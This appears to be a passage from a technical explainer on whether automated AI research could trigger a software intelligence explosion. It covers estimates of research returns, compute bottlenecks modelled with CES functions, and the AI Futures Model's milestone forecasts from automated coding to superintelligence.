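| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (×2) | 2.8 |
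| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains (×1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The answer is very sensitive to these adjustments. For the doubling in the second row, Davidson and Houlden had estimates of about 1.7 from toy experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would lower the final figure to about 1.0, right at the threshold.

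They gave *r* a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2, and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. That percentage is the share of the range that lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it is only as reliable as the range.

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what follows full automation. They assumed that automation at first makes software progress about eight times as fast (range 2 to 32), and that *r* falls to zero as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. More than three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. Three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to compute, which they hold fixed. They don't have much confidence in the specific numbers.

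### Why the true value could be quite different

All these estimates need a count of research effort, and nobody has a good one. Counting only papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that language models later used, such as the computer vision research that inspired the residual connections in today's models. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics. If academic research has grown more slowly than company research, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*.

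The measures of software progress are not much better. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain may come from techniques that help mainly in large training runs. If so, those gains would stop if compute were fixed, and *r* would be lower than the historical record implies.

Even perfect data would leave doubts about the law itself. Economists have tested it on economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times within a few years. The law also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that it therefore predicts infinite progress in five minutes from infinitely many excellent researchers, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

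The condition on *r* also applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out what acceleration would require while people still do some of it. With *r* at 1, a tenfold gain in software efficiency has to raise research effort tenfold to keep up the pace without other inputs. Such a gain adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a tenfold software gain would raise research effort only about fourfold.

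Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep changing, and it appears to have been rising. Their assumption that *r* is 1 may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress has not sped up to match, *r* is lower than they assumed.

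### Efficiency gains and capability gains

The step from Jones's law to the feedback loop works well when better software lets AI run on less compute, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI workers the same chips can run. It's much less clear how many extra workers a smarter AI is equivalent to. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the AI's total output as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't provide a way to measure such a gain. Most estimates of *r* in AI instead use the efficiency of *training*, which isn't a direct measure of how many trained AIs the chips can run.

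Ord points out that a model with only efficiency gains describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Such a model may still give a lower limit on what could happen, since AI researchers could choose to work on intelligence whenever that was more useful.

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration on fixed compute needs both efficiency and capability gains. If AI gets cheaper to run but can't take on new kinds of research task, the tasks left to humans hold everything up. If AI can do more and more tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed supply of AI labour has to spread itself ever more thinly. Each kind of gain therefore has its own returns to research, and both must be above 1:

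*efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs*

*capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research inputs]*

Here σ measures how easily more output on one research task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another, and the human-only tasks have to shrink faster.

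Tadepalli measures efficiency by the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score, combining one estimate for running models with three for training them. Efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, in logarithms, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. Tadepalli then uses METR's time-horizon tasks to estimate how much of the work consists of tasks longer than a given length, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of what humans still do. Excluding the part of the trend that comes from added compute, the capability returns are 3.45.

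Tadepalli then varied the inputs across ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and Tadepalli doesn't present it as one. A more useful finding is that uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The capability estimate seems less reliable than its high value suggests, because it depends on 96 benchmark tasks being a good guide to how long real research tasks are.

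AI could also speed up just one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the total compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles, and the other process then limits further progress. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, particularly where results are easy to check. An acceleration could also stay within AI research if it improves abilities that other work doesn't need. That would greatly affect the gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and the broader milestones after it.

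### The time round the loop

If *r* stays above 1, software efficiency in the equation reaches infinity by a definite date. With the values Chan and colleagues use, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, since software must run into physical limits at some point. Ord argues that the vertical asymptote would be unlikely even if software could improve forever.

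The equation treats feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, an improvement helps only once it is part of a successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit before any date. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the total by that date is also finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote.

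To reach an asymptote, generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to infinity. If the first generation takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year, and even adding the same small amount each time produces an asymptote. No amount of improvement per generation is enough if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because those times add up to more than any finite period.

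Ord thinks generation times can only get so short. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, but they improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and their gains would soon run out. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Growth would therefore speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off as software approached its limits.

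This still leaves room for extremely fast progress. Suppose each generation doubles software efficiency, the first takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Generations reach that minimum after about 15 months. From then on, software efficiency doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase a year.

The argument also implies that early warning is harder. If an AI's capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but the pattern would also fit growth with no asymptote. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, because growth rates over a limited period can't show whether there is an asymptote.

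For takeoff forecasts, the length of each AI generation matters more than whether capability would ever become infinite, because every milestone lies at a finite level of capability. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, the last stage before superintelligence takes about two months and covers progress that would take humans 95 years. If each generation takes one month, each of the two generations in that stage would have to achieve nearly 50 years of human progress.

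## How much automated research depends on experiment compute

If AI could do everything an AI researcher does, a company might have millions of automated researchers, but it would still have to test their ideas on its chips. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so the number of ideas a company can try depends on its experiment compute, and past some point extra researchers would only be waiting for chips.

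Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how limited experiment compute could stop an acceleration. At first, more AI researchers would make better use of the chips. Once they had made every experiment as informative as possible, adding researchers would not help. Later improvements would also take more experiments to find than earlier ones, so progress would begin to slow if compute stayed fixed.

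How serious this is depends on how easily research labour can stand in for experiments.

### The CES function

Economists often describe such trade-offs with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines two inputs into one output, and a single number, σ, sets how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. With *K* for experiment compute and *L* for research labour, the combined research input is

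*F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. In the growth law, *F* takes the place of labour, so research effort becomes *R = F^λ*. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. When σ is very large, either can replace the other almost completely. (Tadepalli's σ in the previous section compared one research task with another, whereas this one compares labour with experiment compute.)

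Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research input then approaches a ceiling:

*F = γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K*

Economists call such inputs complements. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so research input grows without limit as labour grows, and the inputs are called substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes *K^γ × L^(1−γ)*, which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labour.

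With equal weights on both inputs and fixed compute, research input rises by these multiples:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Epoch AI researchers who made the bottleneck argument pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They thought a value this low would end a software explosion before software became ten times as efficient. The growth law leads to a similar result. If λ and β are both 1, software efficiency *S* grows at the rate *F/S*, where *F* is research input. Even with *F* at its ceiling of 5.7 times today's level, growth is back to today's rate once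 software is 5.7 times as efficient. Forethought collected other estimates from the wider economy, which run from about 0.45 to 0.87 and imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100 times today's research input.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for sustained acceleration on fixed compute after full automation. If σ is above 1, the returns to research *r* must exceed 1, as in the model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, *r* × (1 − γ) must exceed 1, which is harder. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of humans could then set off an explosion without AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

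A σ below 1 also ties software progress much more closely to the supply of chips. Once AI labour is abundant, research input grows only as fast as experiment compute, and software efficiency grows *r* times as fast. At *r* = 0.8, each order of magnitude of compute growth brings 0.8 orders of magnitude of software growth, compared with four in the previous section's model, which did not require experiments.

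### Evidence from AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the estimate of σ comes from how the companies responded. If the relative price of compute halves, a company that minimizes its costs should increase its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ. If σ is 0.7, compute per employee rises 1.6-fold, so spending on compute falls relative to spending on staff. If σ is 2, it rises fourfold, and relative spending on compute doubles.

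In the baseline model, which uses the raw amount of research compute, the estimated σ is 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and fixed compute would not put a ceiling on research.

The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of such experiments is

*E = x × research compute / training compute*

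where *x* is larger if researchers can learn the same thing from smaller experiments. Compute got cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies shifted their budgets towards compute all the same, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace the experiments with staff. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

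Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, which slightly overstates the similarity for the last row, since 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, though, that value would still allow research input to rise more than 300-fold.

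It is unclear which model is right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ. Doing so lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero.

The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate can't reflect any real changes in it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The −0.10 figure therefore deserves little weight, although it remains a serious possibility that research needs large experiments.

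Additional chips also have different effects in the two models. In the baseline, doubling a company's compute doubles the compute available to its researchers. In the near-frontier model, a company that doubles both its training runs and its experiment budget can run no more experiments than before. The extra chips produce a more capable AI system but don't increase research input.

### What compute and labour are worth today

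The AI Futures Project drew on interviews and surveys instead. It estimates that ten times as much experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, and that 100 times as much parallel coding labour would multiply it by about 2. Dividing the logarithms turns these into elasticities, the percentage change in research effort for each 1% change in an input:

*compute: log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.4*

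*coding labour: log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.15*

By these figures, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises research effort about as much as a sixfold increase in experiment compute. If experiment compute doubled in a year instead of tripling, research effort would rise about 1.3-fold instead of 1.55-fold.

Labour looks weak here partly because the figure covers only coding. An AI that automated all research would also choose the experiments and might think much faster than people. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers about what would happen if 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every human researcher. Their overall guesses imply that software would progress about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement imply 28 times. With 900 times the labour, equal weights and λ at 1, the CES function gives a tenfold speed-up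 at a σ of 0.83 and a 30-fold speed-up at a σ of 1. So these researchers seem to expect a milder bottleneck than the factory estimates imply, though they were guessing about AIs unlike any they had worked with.

Other estimates of the compute elasticity vary. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, it should equal compute's share of research spending, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts at about two-thirds. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecasts thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.22. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.5 in their simulations for Forethought, and their estimate of 1.2 for *r* already accounts for it.

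The differences matter a great deal if σ is 1, because fixed compute then multiplies *r* by 1 − γ. Treating each elasticity as the weight γ and starting from the estimate of 1.9 for language models gives:

| Basis for the compute elasticity | Elasticity | *r* on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of research spending | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Assumption in Davidson and Houlden's simulations | 0.5 | 0.95 |
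| AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| *AI 2027* interviews about a tenfold cut | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Progress accelerates in the last two cases but not in the first two, even though σ and the original estimate of *r* are the same in all four.

These elasticities describe research as people do it now. Under the CES function, the elasticity changes as labour becomes abundant. Suppose it starts at 0.4 and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.71, the elasticity rises to about 0.8, so slower compute growth would slow research twice as much as today's surveys suggest. If σ is 2, the elasticity falls to about 0.06 and compute growth hardly affects research. The AI Futures Model is closer to the first case, since more coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

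### Ways round the bottleneck

Forethought argues that the factory estimates exaggerate the problem. Those studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, while automating research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Over longer periods, economists find values of σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Human organisations take years to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

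These are good reasons to distrust 0.7 as an estimate for AI research, but they don't establish the right value. Forethought bases its estimate on what a huge supply of skilled labour could do with fixed compute. AIs could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and make all the code more efficient. Forethought finds it implausible that all this would speed up software progress less than tenfold. With equal weights, a speed-up of at least tenfold would rule out any σ below about 0.77.

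Most of these gains, however, may happen only once. If AIs learned to get the same information from experiments a thousandth of the size, *x* in the near-frontier model would rise 1,000-fold, and so would the number of useful experiments. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed value of *x*, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Unless the AIs kept finding ways to shrink the experiments, research would reach a higher ceiling and then slow down. That slowdown matters less for milestone forecasts, because AI could pass several milestones before reaching a ceiling 1,000 times higher.

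More efficient software could provide a lasting solution to the compute bottleneck. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI workers and the number of experiments they can run on models of a given capability. Doubling both inputs to the CES function doubles its output whatever the value of σ, so acceleration again requires only that *r* be above 1.

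This works if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain useful. If researchers need to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms make the frontier model more capable too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger training runs, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might improve their methods.

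There is some historical evidence for the optimists' view. According to Forethought, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. Software progress didn't slow, as it should have if such experiments were a hard bottleneck. But larger training runs may have sustained that progress, since some methods help only at large scale.

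AI researchers could also turn to work that needs fewer large experiments, such as generating training data or improving the tools and instructions around an existing model. The CES function treats experiments as necessary for every kind of progress, but a company needs only one approach that works with fewer of them. It is unclear how much progress such approaches would produce.

Overall, Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1 and that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. But σ matters early on even within that range. With 1,000 times the labour, research input rises 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1, a difference large enough to turn a four-month gap between milestones into one of about a year.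 In a 2026 note for METR, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say they don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, including experiments, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. If a team with a tenth of the usual budget discovered nearly as much as the others, experiment compute would matter less than the spending figures suggest.

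Varying only compute, however, would measure today's elasticity rather than σ. To estimate σ, the trial would also have to vary labour, for instance by giving some teams far more AI agents than others. If the extra agents stopped helping much sooner in teams with little compute, that would be evidence that compute and labour are complements. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ.

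Researchers could also take methods that worked in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If the best methods at small scale usually remained the best at large scale, companies could skip most near-frontier experiments. The final test requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

Those companies' accounts already contain other useful evidence. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both want the companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI workers. These figures would replace the single ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to apply to every company. They would also provide a test of whether labour and experiments are complements or substitutes. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share of the budget spent on experiments should grow if they are complements, and the share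 spent on AI workers should grow if they are substitutes.

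## How the AI Futures Model gets from automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model combines the growth law for software with the trade-off between labour and experiments, and adds research taste. The AI Futures Project released it in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It has 33 parameters by METR's count, but the loop they control has only a few steps. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler alternative, summarised the equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the December forecast.

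### Once round the loop

The model divides the leading company's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. Effective compute, *E*, is the training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

One reader asked why the company wouldn't divide its compute in the best way. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, replied that "best" is hard to define. A company that wanted to maximize its effective compute at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch all of it to training, which seemed unnatural to him.

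As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share *f* of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

*f = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−v × log(E/E₀)))*

Here *v* sets the curve's steepness and *E₀* its midpoint. The curve levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a finite value of *E*, where AI can do every coding task. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. METR's note calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

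AI coders also get more efficient at tasks they can already do. The labour that goes into a task is

*G = H + η × A*

where *H* is human labour, *A* is the compute running AI coders on that task, and η is the amount of work they do per unit of compute. η is zero until AI can do the task, and then rises as a power of effective compute. A CES function combines the tasks into total coding labour, *L*. By default its σ is 1/3, so extra work on one task makes up poorly for a shortfall on another:

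*L = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)*

As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do. Until coding is fully automated, total coding labour rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*)^1.5, where *f* is the share of tasks AI does. This limit is about 2.8 when AI does half of the tasks.

Next, the model combines coding labour with experiment compute, *K*, to get experiment throughput, *X*, the rate at which the company can carry out experiments:

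*X = [α × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns to compute and to parallel coding labour. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87 and makes the two inputs mild complements. Kwa's own model sets σ to 1. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, avoided that value because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress without extra labour. Kwa finds that result less implausible than Lifland does, and thinks the choice has little effect over the range that matters.

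A weight α of about 0.66 reproduces the interview and survey figures from the previous section, including the 15-fold limit on what coding labour alone can achieve. With that weight and a constant human staff, the formulas give:

| Share of coding automated | Coding labour, at most | Experiment throughput, at most | With ten times the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 2.6× |
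| 50% | 2.8× | 1.2× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 32× | 1.7× | 4.8× |
| 99% | 1,000× | 2.7× | 8.2× |
| All, with unlimited AI labour | no limit | 15× | 67× |

Automating 90% of coding therefore helps less than a tenfold increase in experiment compute with no AI coders. This is why AI speeds up research so little early in the forecast. With Lifland's December settings, AI was speeding up software research overall by a factor of only 1.1 at the time.

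Research taste, *T*, then multiplies throughput. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. An AI with median taste would raise the company's average by about 12%, since it improves on only the weaker half of the staff. An AI at the 99.9th percentile would raise the average about 3.4-fold, and further gains in its taste would benefit nearly all the company's research.

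Throughput and taste together give research effort, and the growth law turns research effort into software progress:

*R = T × X*

*dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R*

Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the loop starts again.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The loop determines how fast AI progresses, but the forecast also needs to estimate how much more progress is needed to reach the Automated Coder (AC). The December version estimated this by extrapolating the relationship between time horizon and effective compute until the horizon was long enough for an AC.

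Lifland required a horizon of around 125 years of human work. Kokotajlo used a shorter one because he thought AI would need far less to remove coding as the bottleneck.

The forecasters also disagree with their critics about the shape of the trend. If AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite. The forecasters therefore expect each doubling to need less additional effective compute than the last. To see how much this matters, suppose that today's horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes 5.5 months, Lifland's median in December. In calendar time, with a working year of 2,000 hours, reaching AC would take:

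| Horizon needed for AC | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 125 years of work | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

In the full model, METR found that changing how much easier each doubling gets could move AC from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming a plain exponential trend delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

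In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other anchors and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If this quantity grows exponentially,

*months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings and takes 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

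| Changed estimate | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is 1.04 now | 44 |
| Uplift is 1.4 now | 28 |
| Uplift is 3 now | 16 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift is 32 at AC | 25 |

The starting value is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure. It is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 uplift found in a METR study, a range that was probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average answer was 4.

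The answer also depends on how researchers ask the question. In METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), participants reported a median speed-up of 3, but said AI had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even if the dashboard isn't important to the project. METR considers value closer to what researchers usually want to measure with such surveys. The difference between 1.4 and 3 alone moves the forecast date of AC by about a year.

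The doubling time rests on even less evidence. Surveys of Anthropic employees put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The later survey also came after the release of an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but Kokotajlo points out that a constant bias would not affect the growth. He still chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

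The full model uses the same evidence less directly. Today's uplift and its doubling time determine the position and steepness of the automation curve, and AC is reached at the point on the curve where AI alone can replace the coding staff. In the median case, coding uplift has reached 32 by then. Uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially until shortly before AC, when growth speeds up because few tasks are left for humans.

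The remaining anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they think a company would have when it first built an automated coder (AC). Because the trend links revenue to capability rather than to time, a slowdown in data centre construction can push back the forecast date. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company devotes to customers. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate is 5- to 7-fold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year.

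All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, somewhat more confident. But Lifland had looked at the simple uplift calculation before choosing uplift settings, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced the estimates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had estimated each anchor.

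### What limits each stage

Until the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, people still do some of the coding and choose almost all of the experiments, so most progress comes from growing compute and human research. More compute allows both larger training runs and more experiments.

Once AC arrives, coding labour is plentiful and experiment compute becomes the main limit on throughput. The company can progress faster only by getting more chips or choosing better experiments. How long it takes to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. If AI's taste is already close to a top researcher's when AC arrives, this stage may be very short.

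An SAR must provide the research taste using no more than 1% of the company's compute, on top of the 5% that an AC may use for coding. After SAR, human labour no longer matters and more coding labour helps less and less, but experiment compute is still scarce. Progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) therefore depends on compute growth and on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

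### The taste-only singularity

In what the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", better taste would be enough to keep progress accelerating after full automation, without extra compute or coding labour.

Suppose the AI's taste is proportional to *E^m*, so that *m* is the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. On fixed compute, effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency, and research effort grows as *S^m*. The growth law becomes

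*growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)*

Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β. This is the earlier condition that the returns to research exceed 1, with *m* taking the place of the returns to more parallel labour. The forecasters express the result as the ratio between the times that successive doublings of research speed take:

*b = 2^(β/m − 1)*

In the median case from December 2025, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so *b* is 1.2 and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. At this value of *m*, doubling research speed requires software about 16 times as efficient. Each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the one before.

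In 38% of simulations, *b* was below 1, so each doubling took less time than the one before. In 17%, acceleration was at least as sharp as in the median case of the older *AI 2027* model, where *b* was about 0.7. That proportion rose to 35% among simulations that produced a Superhuman Coder in 2027, because some settings make AI more useful both before and after coding is automated, and because the forecasters assumed that rapid improvements in coding and taste tend to occur together.

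The estimate of *m* relies on how fast AI passed through the range of human ability in other skills. In August 2026, influenced by a forthcoming evaluation from the research group P-Zero, Lifland raised the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo uses 3 and 4, and Halstead uses 2.69 and 4.35. Scaling the December value of *m* to match, and leaving β alone, gives a rough idea of what these differences mean:

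| Forecaster's taste settings | Approximate *m* | Each doubling of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Colleagues who have discussed the same evidence for months therefore make estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. The threshold only partly determines how quickly a simulation reaches ASI, because *b* excludes compute growth and any further gains from automated coding. Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI quickly.

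### How long takeoff lasts

Some simulations go from SAR to ASI within months. In others the acceleration fizzles out, and AI reaches ASI only after compute has grown further. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted the model's results as follows:

| AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Within three years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

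The largest adjustment concerns takeoffs of moderate length. The model leaves out AI's contributions to hardware and the wider economy, which Lifland thinks could get AI to superintelligence within three years even if software alone couldn't. The adjustment also allows for a shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and had a median of 1.5 years. He trusts the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of AC, because forecasters understand the later period poorly.

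In August 2026 Halstead adjusted both ends of the forecast for the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). To represent hardware automation, Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. In a quarter of simulations Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps of real research can't happen any faster.

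Even after these adjustments, the range still includes very slow takeoffs. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the 80th percentile for the time from AC to ASI at ten years or perhaps a little more. Lifland also warned against estimating the time between milestones by subtracting their median dates. At the time, Lifland's median dates for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but the median gap between them was only about 1.25 years. A minority of very slow simulations can make the later milestone's median date much later while barely changing the median gap.

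How fast AI's taste improves with effective compute matters most for the length of takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that almost no public research had studied it. Kwa's notes on the model's sensitivity analysis list several other settings that can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years:

- how far beyond SAR an AI has to go to reach TED-AI
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's
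- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how good AI's taste is when AC arrives

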